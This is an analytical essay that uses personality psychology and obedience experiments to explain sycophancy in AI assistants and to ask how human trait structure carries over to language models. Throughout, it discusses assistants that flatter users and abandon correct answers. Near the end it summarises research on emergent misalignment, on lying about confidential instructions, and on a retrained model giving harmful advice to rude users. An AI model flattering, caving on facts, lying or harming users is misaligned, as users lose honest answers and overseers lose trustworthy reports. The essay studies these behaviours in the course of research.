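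Emotional validation, as Ye and colleagues describe it, means endorsing the user's emotional reactions whether or not they are warranted. The nearest scales are Tender-Mindedness in the NEO and, in HEXACO, Altruism and Sentimentality, which includes an empathic sensitivity to other people's feelings. These traits involve being moved by someone's feelings, which does not require agreeing with them. A soft-hearted friend might feel sorry for a user who is furious with the rival café owner and still think the owner did nothing wrong. Assistants often fail to make this distinction. Ye and colleagues cite work with the ELEPHANT test in which models endorsed users' actions even when an online community had judged those actions wrong. A model that does this neglects the people affected by those actions, which we would not expect of a generally sympathetic person.

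The last behaviour is needless apology, as when an assistant apologises for "the confusion" after giving a correct answer. Researchers have rarely studied it, and none of the 24 behaviours in Ye and colleagues' expert survey is an apology. The psychologist Patrick Dunlop and colleagues gave HEXACO personality questionnaires to more than 150 Australians and 200 Canadians, and to observers who knew them well. According to the University of Western Australia (2015), honest and humble people were the most willing to apologise. Dunlop suspected that people low in Honesty-Humility apologise mainly when it benefits them, for example to somebody influential, but the study did not test this.

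The finding only partly applies to assistants, because admitting a real fault differs from confessing to one that doesn't exist. It does mean that frequent apologies are not a sign of a character low in Sincerity. The apologies may have a simpler explanation. *People who apologise a lot are seen as more warm and sincere* (Young, 2022) describes research by Karina Schumann and colleagues on how people judge frequent apologisers. If the people who rate assistants react the same way, they will tend to prefer the apologetic reply whether or not the assistant made a mistake.

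### People-pleasing in humans

Psychologists have also directly studied several kinds of people-pleasing, under different names. The kinds differ in what the pleaser wants and whether they have to say anything false.

Ingratiation is the calculating kind of sycophancy. Edward E. Jones made it a subject of research with his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. An ingratiator tries to become more attractive to a particular person, often one with power over them, by paying compliments, agreeing with their opinions or presenting themselves in a good light. Flattery and yielding therefore occur together as tactics with the same goal. In *Personality and Workplace Impression Management* (2015), Bourdage, Wiltshire and Lee found that employees low in Honesty-Humility used more of these tactics. Ingratiation doesn't require lying, since a useful compliment can also be true, but an ingratiator chooses the compliment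 for its effect, largely regardless of whether it is true.

Sociotropy is a strong need for other people's approval and closeness. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck proposed it as a vulnerability to depression, and it correlates with Neuroticism and depressive symptoms. In an experiment reported in *People-Pleasing through Eating* (Exline et al., 2012), an actor posing as a participant took a few sweets and then offered the bowl to a student. Students high in sociotropy ate more, apparently in part to make the other person comfortable. These students did not lie, but someone who dreads disapproval has an obvious reason to keep disagreement to themselves.

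Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz use the term "unmitigated communion" for caring about others to the point of neglecting oneself. It correlates with distress and low self-esteem, whereas ordinary warmth towards others does not. It typically involves doing too much for people, such as driving a cousin to the airport while running a fever of 39 degrees, and it doesn't involve dishonesty. It has a serious flaw as a model for assistants, because it harms the person who pleases others, whereas an assistant's undeserved praise harms the user.

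Lies told to spare someone's feelings resemble the soup-shop reply more closely than sociotropy or unmitigated communion does. In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) asked people to give feedback on a badly written essay. Participants gave more inflated feedback when the researchers had led them to feel compassion for the writer. In a second study, people with a more compassionate disposition also gave more inflated feedback.

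That result complicates the match between unwarranted praise and low Sincerity. Lee and Ashton describe people who flatter to obtain favours, but someone who tells a kind lie isn't after a favour. Two people could tell the essay's author the same lie, one out of unusual compassion and the other because they are low in Honesty-Humility and want a favour from the author.

### Four accounts of sycophancy

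These comparisons suggest four accounts of what sycophancy is in human terms:

- **Compliance:** sycophancy is high Compliance and nothing else.
- **Politeness:** yielding and keeping to rules are both part of Politeness.
- **Compassion:** sycophancy is misdirected concern for the user's feelings.
- **Insincerity:** flattery is low Sincerity, joined to high Flexibility.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each account fits the five behaviours, along with the refusal to help with serious harm.

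| Behaviour | Compliance | Politeness | Compassion | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way on a correct answer | Good | Good | Poor | Good, through Flexibility |
| Unwarranted praise | Poor | Poor | Good, as a kind lie | Good |
| Withheld criticism | Good | Good | Good | Good, through Flexibility |
| Emotional validation | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Needless apology | Good | Good | Partial | Partial |
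| Refusing to help with serious harm | Needs another trait | Partial | Good | Needs another trait |

The Insincerity account fits the sycophantic behaviours best overall, but it also assumes the most about motives.

### The Compliance account

The Compliance account is appealing because it is simple, and some researchers already talk as if it were true. Batzner and colleagues point out that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper in 2024. Batzner and colleagues recommend terms like this for any study that hasn't measured how people perceive the replies. The account is also compatible with harmlessness. People can be very deferential about restaurants and still have limits, so the account would need only one further trait to explain the assistant's refusal over the sedative.

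Unprompted praise is the main difficulty for the view that sycophancy is conflict avoidance. Praise may sometimes prevent conflict, but a bland reply would prevent it just as well.

The other difficulty is that models yield to sources of information as well as to people. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a credible source, when half the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The models seem to differ in how easily anything in the prompt influences them. Compliance means deferring to other people, so it would be odd to call someone compliant for believing a textbook.

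The user still had more influence than a neutral third party making the same claim, which offers the account some support. That extra influence might reflect deference, or a reasonable guess that users know something about their own questions.

### The Politeness account

On this account, Compliance and Straightforwardness both belong mainly to Politeness. An assistant that gives in over the soup shop and refuses over the sedative would therefore be very polite, and its behaviour would not be a dissociation that needs explaining.

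Two behaviours are not necessarily separate just because they feel different. Whether they count as dissociated depends on how broad a trait we compare them with. HEXACO puts these two in separate factors, so under that model the same transcript would score high on both.

The account explains flattery less well. Straightforwardness is associated with Politeness, so polite people tend to be less manipulative than others. If anything, a polite assistant should rarely give false compliments.

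Politeness also doesn't fully explain the refusal. It restrains what people themselves do to others, but the assistant had to turn down a user who wanted help drugging a rival and then complained about the answer. Polite people are a little less assertive than average, and a very polite person might never drug the rival's coffee but still reluctantly name a pill when a friend insists.

### The Compassion account

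The Compassion account can explain the refusal without any extra trait, because concern for people covers the rival as well as the user. It also has some support from the way readers perceive sycophantic replies. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's sycophancy, empathy and personality. Two of their studies, with 291 and 295 people, used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

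The sycophancy ratings formed three groups: Uncritical Agreement, Obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and Excitement. Uncritical Agreement correlated with perceived empathy at .34 in both studies. Obsequiousness barely correlated with it (.09 and −.06), and readers trusted obsequious chatbots less. So readers tended to see agreement, but not flattery, as caring. These are perceptions, and a chatbot could seem caring because it agrees.

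The view that sycophancy comes from concern for the user works least well on factual questions. The answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question has little effect on anyone's feelings, yet models often give in to users on such questions. This view also has to explain why a caring assistant would let a user remortgage their house without mentioning the risk, when a caring friend would mention it.

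Defenders of the compassion explanation can reply that compassion is often short-sighted. Lupoli and colleagues found that compassionate people inflated their feedback partly because they put more weight on preventing emotional harm, even though an honest review might have helped the writer more. This is plausible, but the assistant would then have to overlook the harm to the user's savings while foreseeing the harm from poisoning the rival's coffee. If it does so because poisoning is easier to recognise as harmful, then its ability to recognise harm matters at least as much as its compassion.

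### The Insincerity account

The Insincerity account requires two traits, but together they cover both yielding and flattery, which people combine when they ingratiate themselves. Jain, Yost and Abdullah propose an ingratiating mode with the same two facets plus Liveliness. The modest correlation between HEXACO Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility implies that the combination is not rare in people.

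Rehani and colleagues' ratings fit this division fairly well. When readers judged that the chatbot flattered excessively, they also tended to judge that it "prioritized getting in A's good graces", where A is the user. Uncritical Agreement correlated with perceived Agreeableness at .48 and .32, and Obsequiousness at .29 and .04. Readers therefore linked agreement to an agreeable personality more reliably than they linked flattery to one. Part of this difference may come from the short personality questionnaire, because one of its Agreeableness items is about finding fault with others, which is close to asking about disagreement again.

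Other results from the same project are less helpful to the account. The researchers dropped their authenticity items on sincerity and naturalness because these related inconsistently to the other items. This is weak evidence that sycophantic replies don't seem insincere, because the chatbots in that first study differed in their empathy instructions, not in sycophancy. In any case, skilled flattery doesn't seem insincere.

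A bigger worry is that low Sincerity may come with other undesirable traits. Lee and Ashton describe people very low in Honesty-Humility as flattering others to get what they want and as inclined to break rules for profit. If the assistant were like them, its firm refusals would be surprising. In 2025 Jain and colleagues included low Fairness, a willingness to cheat or steal, in their proposed trait mixture for strategic flattery, but their 2026 version replaced it with low Sincerity. This change matters a great deal because a flatterer who also cheats is a poor model for a harmless assistant, whereas someone can be insincere in conversation and still be scrupulous about money.

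Even low Fairness wouldn't determine how such a person responds to the sedative request, because Fairness concerns taking advantage of others for one's own gain. Altruism is the HEXACO scale closest to that refusal, and people who score high on it avoid causing harm. Lee and Ashton treat it as an interstitial scale, meaning it belongs to none of the six factors alone. The Insincerity account can therefore add high Altruism without contradiction, though a person who is insincere, accommodating and kind is somewhat unusual.

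### Insincerity without a wish for favours

An assistant has no evident wish for favours such as promotions or invitations. Batzner and colleagues note that a human motive is essential to the historical idea of sycophancy. If a wish for favours is also essential to low Sincerity, the trait can't apply to an assistant, however much it flatters.

The best reply is that training on approval plays a similar role. If raters tended to prefer flattering replies, the assistant praises the soup shop because praise earned approval in the past. A flattering courtier has also learned that praise earns approval, but has a conscious plan as well. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and male bees pollinate them while trying to mate. Biologists call this deception, although orchids have no desires.

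This reply means we can't rule out low Sincerity on principle, but past reward for a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour now aims at reward. Someone who flatters for gain will stop when the listener has nothing left to give, while a trained habit may continue regardless of who is listening. The private-grader test suggests that factual yielding, at least, doesn't depend on an audience. That result may not carry over to praise, because Shapira and colleagues did not run the test on praise and found no consistent evidence that excessive praise shares a mechanism with factual yielding.

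Raters presumably also approved of warmth, correct answers and refusals to help someone drug another person, and nobody would call all of these insincere. A history of approval therefore does not show that a behaviour is insincere. It is equally compatible with the Compassion account, since people like to be comforted.

The praise would be insincere, with or without a motive, if the assistant gave the user a different assessment from the one it would otherwise give. Researchers can measure the difference by submitting the soup-shop plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant calls the plan brilliant only when it belongs to the user, the praise isn't an honest assessment in any useful sense. If the stranger gets the same praise, the assistant may just be bad at judging such plans.

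Researchers could vary the user to distinguish a flatterer from a kind liar, since a gap alone would not separate them. A kind liar should exaggerate most to someone who sounds fragile, while a flatterer should exaggerate most to someone whose approval is valuable.

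## Experiments on whether accommodating people keep moral limits

Accommodating people do not reliably keep their moral limits when an authority figure pressures them in person. In the first obedience experiment to link behaviour to the Big Five, more agreeable participants gave somewhat stronger electric shocks to a stranger. When nobody applies pressure, how accommodating people are has almost no bearing on how fairly they divide money, which depends more on their Honesty-Humility.

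Experiments are useful here because people are poor judges of their own limits. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, gave 414 people a vivid account of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment and asked how far they would have gone. They generally predicted that they would obey much less than Milgram's participants had, even though half of them had just read that 65% of those participants obeyed to the end.

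### A game show with electric shocks

In Milgram's experiments, a scientist told volunteers to test a stranger's memory and punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers weren't supposed to know that. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that 25 of the 40 volunteers in the baseline version went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

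Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, studied people who had taken part in a French version of Milgram's experiment staged as a television quiz. A supposed producer told each participant that they and another player were testing the pilot of a new show. The other player, an actor, sat strapped to a chair in a closed chamber and made 24 mistakes in recalling 27 pairs of words. For each mistake, the participant had to give him a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460.

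The participant heard grunts from 80 volts, then cries of pain, then screams and pleas to stop, and nothing after 420 volts. If the participant hesitated, the host, a national television weather presenter, had five set phrases to urge them on. One was "the rules say you must go on", and the last was "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?" In the standard version, 81% of participants continued to the end.

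About eight months later, interviewers telephoned people from the versions in which the host had stayed on stage. They presented the call as an opinion poll and did not mention the show. Sixty-six people rated themselves on 40 adjectives covering the Big Five. More agreeable people tended to give stronger shocks, with a rank correlation of .26 (based on the order of people's scores rather than their exact values). Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dutiful, correlated with shock strength at .34. The correlations for the other three traits were close to zero.

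A correlation of .26 is modest. If shock strength had followed a bell curve, about 58% of the people in the upper half on Agreeableness would also have been in the upper half for shocks, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from .03 to .47. Roughly three-quarters of participants went to the maximum of 460 volts, so the result depends heavily on the fifteen or so who stopped earlier.

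Another weakness is that participants described their personalities after the experiment, which might have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely because personality is fairly stable, but they can't rule it out.

The questionnaire was too short to give facet scores, which is the study's main limitation for the question of accommodating people. Bègue and colleagues expected their result partly because Compliance is a facet of Agreeableness, and because agreeable people avoid breaking norms or upsetting others. But every choice in the studio upset somebody, since stopping would disappoint the host and continuing would hurt the man in the chamber. Compliance might have pushed people to continue while compassion held them back, and a single Agreeableness score would show only the net effect.

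The experiment also poses a problem for the Politeness account of sycophancy, which treats giving way and following rules as parts of one trait. When an assistant refuses to help drug a rival café owner, the rules protect the victim. On the game show, the host set the rules, so a person who respected rules had one more reason to continue. Respect for rules is therefore a weak protection when the person applying the pressure also makes the rules.

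### Other obedience experiments

Some evidence suggests that the kind side of Agreeableness holds people back from causing harm. Bègue and Vezirian (2024), in *Instrumental harm toward animals in a milgram-like experiment in France*, had participants give increasing doses of a toxic chemical to a large robotic fish. Participants believed the fish was real and knew that the higher doses were lethal. Most of them killed it, and people low in empathy went significantly further than others. Harming a fish is different from harming a person, who could plead with participants to stop.

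But compassion may not be enough to make someone refuse. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a 2011 analysis of participants' comments in a Milgram-type experiment. Concern for the victim could make people reluctant without making them disobey. A sense of personal responsibility mattered more in the decision to resist.

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoided the problem of cover stories by using real shocks. The 180 volunteers, recruited in pairs, took turns as the agent, who pressed the buttons, and the "victim", who received mildly painful shocks on the hand. The agent heard orders through headphones, 64 to give a shock and 32 not to, and could watch the victim's hand on a screen. Most volunteers also had a round in which they could choose freely. They gave shocks on 32% of trials in that round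 and 68% under orders.

Caspar did not measure Agreeableness, but the questionnaires covered empathy, authoritarianism and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Only two scores were reliably linked to refusing to give shocks. People who attached more moral importance to authority (−.26) or purity (−.30) refused less often.

Harm that people choose freely seems to be linked to different traits than harm they do under orders. In the experiments reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), participants could decide whether to order shocks for a victim. The number they ordered correlated at .37 with a measure of primary psychopathy, which covers callousness and manipulation. The comparison is rough because the analysis was exploratory and the task was different, but it fits the idea that callous people do more harm on their own initiative, while deference is enough for someone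 to do harm under orders.

Deference to authority is narrower than Compliance, since someone can readily obey officials but quarrel with everyone else. It may also better predict who will obey. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, tested 600 students across six experimental conditions and found that those low in right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to submit to established authorities, were the most likely to disobey. On the French game show, people who rated themselves further left politically gave weaker shocks. That correlation (.32) was slightly larger than the one for Agreeableness.

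Some studies have found no effect of personality. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request to 149 people. About 77% complied, 14% refused, and the rest reported the experimenter's misconduct. According to Bègue and colleagues, none of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who did not.

Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, report that whistleblowing in that experiment had tiny correlations with Honesty-Humility (.02) and HEXACO Agreeableness (.07). But only about 13 people reported the experimenter, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

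Honesty-Humility did seem to matter when reporting cost money. In *Business Ethics in Organizations*, Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) paired students playing employees with managers who could keep money intended for charity. Of 111 managers, 88 kept it, and 33 employees reported them even though reporting lost both players money. Honesty-Humility correlated with reporting at .30.

However, Fischer and Gollwitzer predicted a similar link in *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions* but did not find it among 724 people who read about wrongdoing at work. The difference may be because reading about a scenario has no real consequences for the reader and involves no real victim.

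The evidence that agreeable people are *more* willing to do harm under orders therefore comes mainly from one small study. But none of these experiments shows that people who give way easily are better than others at refusing such orders.

### Fairness when nobody applies pressure

Economic games test a different kind of moral limit. Players are tempted to keep more money for themselves, but nobody tells them to do anything wrong.

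Zhao and colleagues also had their 340 American participants play two short games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, the participant had 10 points, worth a dollar in total, and decided how many to give to a partner who had no say. Participants gave away about a third on average, and 28% kept everything.

In the other game, the participant watched someone else act as the dictator. Person A had 10 points and could give Person B between zero and five. The participant had 5 points to spend or keep. Half of the participants played a punishment version, where each point they spent took three points away from Person A. The other half played a recompensation version, where each point they spent gave Person B three points. Participants decided in advance how they would respond to each possible split.

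The table shows how the four traits correlated with the number of points people gave or spent.

| Trait | Given to partner as dictator | Spent on punishing Person A | Spent on repaying Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | .20 | −.01 | .11 |
| Compassion | .13 | .14 | .27 |
| Honesty-Humility | .30 | −.03 | .11 |
| HEXACO Agreeableness | .01 | .01 | .11 |

Politeness and Honesty-Humility correlated with sharing fairly, while Compassion correlated with repaying the victim. Controlling for Politeness reduced Compassion's small correlation with sharing to .03. None of the traits clearly predicted punishment.

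The researchers then tested for a double dissociation, in which one trait better predicts one behaviour and a second trait better predicts another. This is stronger evidence than a single difference, which might arise only because one questionnaire is more accurate.

Among the 170 people who played the recompensation version, fair sharing correlated at .27 with Politeness and .14 with Compassion. Repaying the victim correlated at .27 with Compassion and .11 with Politeness. In one-sided tests, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance in the predicted direction was .03 for sharing and .01 for repaying. Two-sided tests, which count differences in either direction, would roughly double both figures, so the evidence on sharing is fairly thin. The pattern was similar, but a little weaker, with Honesty-Humility in place of Politeness.

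People who gave more in the dictator game also spent more on repaying victims (.42). Personality explains only a small part of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues describe polite, honest people as Good Citizens and compassionate people as Good Samaritans. A Good Citizen doesn't exploit others but may do nothing when someone else does. The sedative request calls for something closer to a Good Samaritan, because the assistant has to protect a third party from the user. The comparison is limited because the Good Samaritans in the game gave up a few cents and didn't have to refuse anyone.

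The result for HEXACO Agreeableness is the most relevant to yielding, because this trait includes readiness to give way. It had essentially no correlation with fair sharing, so knowing that someone is accommodating in this sense barely helps predict whether they will take more than their share when they can get away with it.

An earlier pair of studies with 560 participants helps explain why. In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016) compared the dictator game with a game in which generosity was free, because participants received a fixed payment and chose only how much their partner would receive. Honesty-Humility predicted giving when it was costly but not when it was free. People prone to irritability and anger were less generous when giving was free, but no less generous in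 the dictator game. Politeness predicted giving in all the games.

This suggests that honesty limits greed, while an even temper limits spite. An accommodating person has little spite but may be as greedy as anyone else.

Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness also diverge in research on dishonesty and cheating, workplace delinquency, and crime, according to Zhao and colleagues' review of earlier work. In a typical cheating task, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell who lied, but they can see when a group reports too many sixes. Here too, nobody pressures the participants to cheat, so the task shows whether people have a limit but not whether they can defend it.

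### Moral conviction

A trait describes how someone behaves on average, yet many easy-going people won't change their minds on one or two subjects. Psychologists who study this call it moral conviction, the belief that one's attitude on an issue reflects fundamental right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research. Researchers usually measure moral conviction by asking people about it, for example by having them rate from 1 to 5 how closely their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs. Someone who avoids smoking only because they dislike the smell or because their office forbids it does not have a moral conviction about smoking.

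Skitka and colleagues point out that Milgram drew conclusions about people's ability to resist immoral orders without asking whether participants saw the situation in moral terms. The objection is fair, and Caspar's experiment offers some support for it. Of 70 volunteers who said they had not deliberately disobeyed, 17 explained that the shocks were harmless enough because the experimenter had adjusted them to each person's pain threshold. By their own account, obeying did not require these people to cross a moral limit.

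In theory, moral conviction should weaken both reasons Deutsch and Gerard gave for going along with others. People have little wish to be accepted by those they consider immoral, and little need for other people's judgement when the answer seems obvious to them.

In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) tested the theory on 163 psychology students who opposed the use of torture on suspected terrorists. Each student joined what appeared to be an online group of five that would soon meet face to face to discuss the issue. The other four members were fictitious. In one version all four supported torture, and in another one of them slightly opposed it. After seeing their opinions, the student gave an opinion, then gave one again in private after apparently leaving the group.

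The students' average opinion moved from −2.28 before the experiment to −0.20 in the group, on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). About 80% expressed less opposition than before, 17% did not change, and 2% expressed more. The average opinion they gave in private was almost the same as in the group, at −0.23. They may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said.

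Students with stronger moral convictions yielded less to the group, and the researchers report that this held after they adjusted for students' original opinions, certainty, religious convictions and how important they found the issue. But the effect was small. Moral conviction correlated at −.21 with the support for torture that students expressed to the group, and students with strong convictions had opposed torture more firmly from the start. If we adjust only for original opinions, the published correlations imply a link of about −.12, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so the reported effect depends partly on the other adjustments.

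Most of the students yielded, even though the group's average rating for moral conviction about torture was fairly high, at 3.7 out of 5. Having one ally who slightly opposed torture correlated with resistance about as strongly as moral conviction did.

The evidence on authority is more favourable, though less direct. Skitka and colleagues describe a study of reactions to a 2006 US Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide. People's reactions depended on the strength of their moral convictions about the issue, not on their earlier opinion of the Court. However, disagreeing privately with a distant court is much easier than defying someone in the same room. Aramovich and colleagues mention earlier work on student opinion in which students with strong moral convictions said they would speak out more when the majority was against them, but their behaviour did not show this effect.

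Caspar found the strongest link between morality and refusal. Among the 108 volunteers who said they had deliberately disobeyed, those who gave more weight to moral reasons refused far more often (.55). They gave their reasons afterwards, so some may have chosen the most flattering explanation for a refusal that was partly stubborn.

Moral conviction helps explain how people can yield to others and still keep moral limits, because it concerns a particular issue rather than someone's general character. But neither Aramovich and colleagues nor Caspar measured Compliance, so we don't know whether a conviction protects accommodating people as well as it protects argumentative ones.

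### What breaks the limit and what protects it

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his experiment, and the results varied widely. Haslam and colleagues combined data from 21 versions, in which 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to 450 volts. The table shows some of the versions.

| Version of the experiment | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
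| Baseline: participant gives the shocks and hears the victim through a wall | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Participant holds the victim's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Victim is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "participants" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
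| Participant chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Each version of Milgram's obedience experiment had few participants. Some of them doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the script. But differences this large between versions are unlikely to be due to chance. When participants could choose the voltage, almost nobody went to the maximum, so very few can have wanted to hurt the victim. They had a limit, but direct orders from someone in charge were usually enough to make them exceed it.

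Accommodating people may struggle less with the order itself than with the awkwardness of refusing it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes a recent reinterpretation of Milgram's obedience experiments along these lines. Milgram noted that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped. An average of 55% continued to the end in versions where stopping meant openly confronting the experimenter, compared with 11% in versions where it did not. Other features of the experiment also varied between these versions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to confrontation. But the wish to avoid seeming rude is very close to Compliance, which suggests that a person could care about the victim and still be too polite to stop.

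People can cross a moral limit under very little pressure. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) asked 45 people to drop live beetles into a coffee grinder and switch it on. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. When the experimenter just told participants what to do, 22 of 23 obeyed, most without further urging. When he reminded them that the decision was theirs, only 7 of 22 did it. Those who obeyed minded doing it, but went ahead because nobody had made it easy to refuse. They felt less pleasant and more agitated afterwards than they had after grinding coffee beans.

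A respectable reason makes people even more willing to do harm. Caspar's volunteers refused 43% of the orders to give a shock when they were given no reason, but only 20% when they believed the orders served a study of brain activity. Offering five cents per shock reduced refusals from 45% to 25%. In experiments with the robot fish, Bègue and Vezirian found that people did more harm after writing about the good aspects of science.

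Other people can help someone keep a moral limit, depending on what they do. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell to 10% when two fellow participants refused to continue. On the French game show, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and called for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host dismissed the objection, and 74% of participants still went to the end, not reliably fewer than in the standard version. Seeing someone refuse successfully may help more than hearing that refusing would be right.

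Closeness to the victim also helps people refuse. Participants rarely gave the maximum shock to a friend or relative, though a few minutes' acquaintance may not be enough. Grzyb and Dolinski ran an experiment that stopped at 150 volts, in which some participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the victim the answers. Of these, 77.5% went to the end, compared with 90% of those who had not taught him. That difference could be due to chance, but the participants who had taught him did need more urging.

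In Caspar's experiment, volunteers who felt more responsible for the shocks also refused more often (a correlation of .30). They rated their feelings afterwards, so refusing might have made them feel responsible instead of the other way round. Experimenters in these studies often try to remove the feeling by saying they will take responsibility, as the game-show host did.

Accommodating people are therefore most likely to keep a moral limit when they see the issue as moral, feel the decision is theirs, and can refuse without a confrontation. They are most at risk of abandoning it when a person in charge tells them directly to continue, gives a respectable reason, and accepts the blame.

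The sedative request lacks some of these pressures, because a user has less authority than a scientist running an experiment and offers no good reason for drugging someone. But it resembles the version of Milgram's experiment that produced the most obedience, in which participants only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and 93% of them continued. An assistant that names a sedative would also supply one step and leave the harm to someone else. If it refused only because it was generally agreeable, we might expect its refusals to weaken when the user complained. An assistant that keeps refusing behaves more like a person who firmly believes that poisoning people is wrong.

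## Why human trait structure might carry over to language models

All the evidence so far on how traits go together comes from people. A language model has no genes and no childhood, so it isn't obvious that a correlation found among Oregon homeowners should predict what happens when a developer retrains a model. The best available reason to think it might is that models learn from text written mostly by people.

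The argument for transfer has four steps:

1. Text records which traits go together, both in real people and in fictional characters.
2. A model trained to predict text learns those regularities.
3. Later training selects one character, the assistant that users talk to, from what the model has learned.
4. Pushing one of that character's traits may therefore bring along the traits that usually accompany it in text.

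Human trait structure might carry over to a language model that has learned how people with particular traits tend to talk and act, whether or not the model has feelings or motives.

### Learning characters from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the fullest current version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how books, forum posts and other documents continue. Doing this well takes some grasp of character. In one of their examples, a model that has only been pretrained continues a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, a former colleague who is secretly after the same job. David gives her a lukewarm one. Writing a plausible continuation requires some representation of what David wants and what people in his position tend to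 do.

The second stage, post-training, adjusts what one character says, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish this character from the model that produces it, much as we distinguish a flatterer in a novel from the novelist.

There is good evidence that models learn which traits go together. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, found that general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted correlations between personality items better than the vast majority of lay people. However, the models could have learned these correlations from published psychology research, and a model might be able to estimate them without using them when it plays a character.

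Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared human personality ratings with a language model's internal activity. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across characters. They then had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, act out both ends of 385 scales, and recorded the difference in its internal activity as a direction for each scale. When people's ratings on two scales correlated, the model's directions for those scales tended to be similar too. The human and model patterns correlated at .77, and at .71 when the researchers left out comparisons between near-synonyms.

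Trait directions also seem to survive post-training, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model.

### What a reply implies about the speaker

How training changes a character the model has learned depends on how that training generalises. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

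This explains why models trained to write insecure code without being asked for it sometimes go on to express a wish to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't. If the user explicitly requests insecure code during training, writing it suggests only that the writer follows instructions, and the broader misbehaviour largely disappears.

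Suppose a developer trains a model on the enthusiastic reply about the soup shop. That reply might come from a courtier who wants something, a soft-hearted friend or a person who hates arguments, among others. On this view, the four accounts of sycophancy are competing guesses about which character is speaking, and the side effects of training depend on which character the model infers. Context would also affect the inference, since the same praise would be poor evidence of insincerity if the user had written "I've already signed the lease, so just cheer me up".

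Marks and colleagues similarly expect that training an assistant to deny knowing its confidential instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. It could protect the instructions honestly by saying that it can't share them. Training it to give praise that contradicts its own assessment should also risk making it more willing to lie.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives more direct evidence that human characters can influence an assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The retrained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, the assistant adopted quirks from helpful characters more often than from dismissive ones. Traits therefore seem to transfer more easily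 from characters who already resemble the assistant.

### True correlations or popular impressions?

Text may teach a model what people believe about personality more than what is true. People are prone to halo effects, in which seeing one good quality in someone leads them to assume others. If writers make their kind characters honest and brave as well, a model will learn that these traits go together more closely than they do in real people.

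This objection applies to Geng and colleagues' result, because their reference data record shared impressions of fictional characters, who have no true dispositions to measure. One of the two main dimensions they found in the model covers warmth and includes the cold–warm, vengeful–forgiving and cruel–kind scales. HEXACO assigns forgiveness and sympathy to different factors, so a model that relied mainly on this dimension would link giving way with caring more closely than HEXACO does. But the two dimensions account for only 59% of the variance, and the rest may contain finer distinctions.

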